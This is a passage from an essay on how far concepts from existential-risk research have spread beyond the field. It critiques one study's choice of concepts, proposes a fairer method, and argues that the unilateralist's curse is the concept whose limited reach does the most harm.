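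A bigger problem is that the concepts came already sorted into those that had supposedly spread and those that hadn't, so they aren't a fair sample of what the field has coined. The list leaves out the "anthropic shadow", for example, the idea that we underestimate the risk of some disasters because nobody would be here to observe their aftermath. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom published it in *Risk Analysis* in 2010, which gave it a better route to outside readers than most of the six had. The list also leaves out Bostrom's 2019 "vulnerable world hypothesis", that some future discovery might by default devastate civilisation.

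A better study would list every term that the field's main texts introduce and have people who don't know which terms spread score each one. It would then count the outsiders who use each term within, say, ten years of publication. Cheng and colleagues' method could do part of the counting, but only for terms that appear in titles and abstracts. Someone would still have to read the articles to check what ambiguous terms mean, since "singleton" can refer to a world order or to a baby from a single birth.

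### Does it matter if a concept stays specialised?

Most technical terms never leave their field, and specialists don't consider that a failure. The wise-singleton threshold and technological maturity are useful within particular arguments, and a few hundred attentive readers are enough for that purpose. Popularity would probably have made them vaguer, as it did "existential risk".

Limited spread is a failure for a concept whose author wanted outsiders to act on it. Bostrom presented maxipok in a policy journal as a guide for people acting on behalf of humanity, and by that standard it has failed. The failure matters little if critics are right that maxipok gives bad guidance on large decisions, and Shulman and Thornley have shown that governments could justify much of the same spending with methods they already use. Similarly, philosophers can learn from the astronomical waste argument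 even if finance ministries should not adopt it.

Of these concepts, the unilateralist's curse is the one whose limited spread does the most harm. Scientists with a dangerous result and countries with a gene drive are best placed to cause the harm it describes, but most of these scientists and officials don't read the Effective Altruism Forum. They often know the problem in outline, as the microbiologists at Asilomar did in 1975, but they lack the arithmetic. With it, twenty countries could work out both how likely one of them is to act by mistake and how likely one veto is to block something good.
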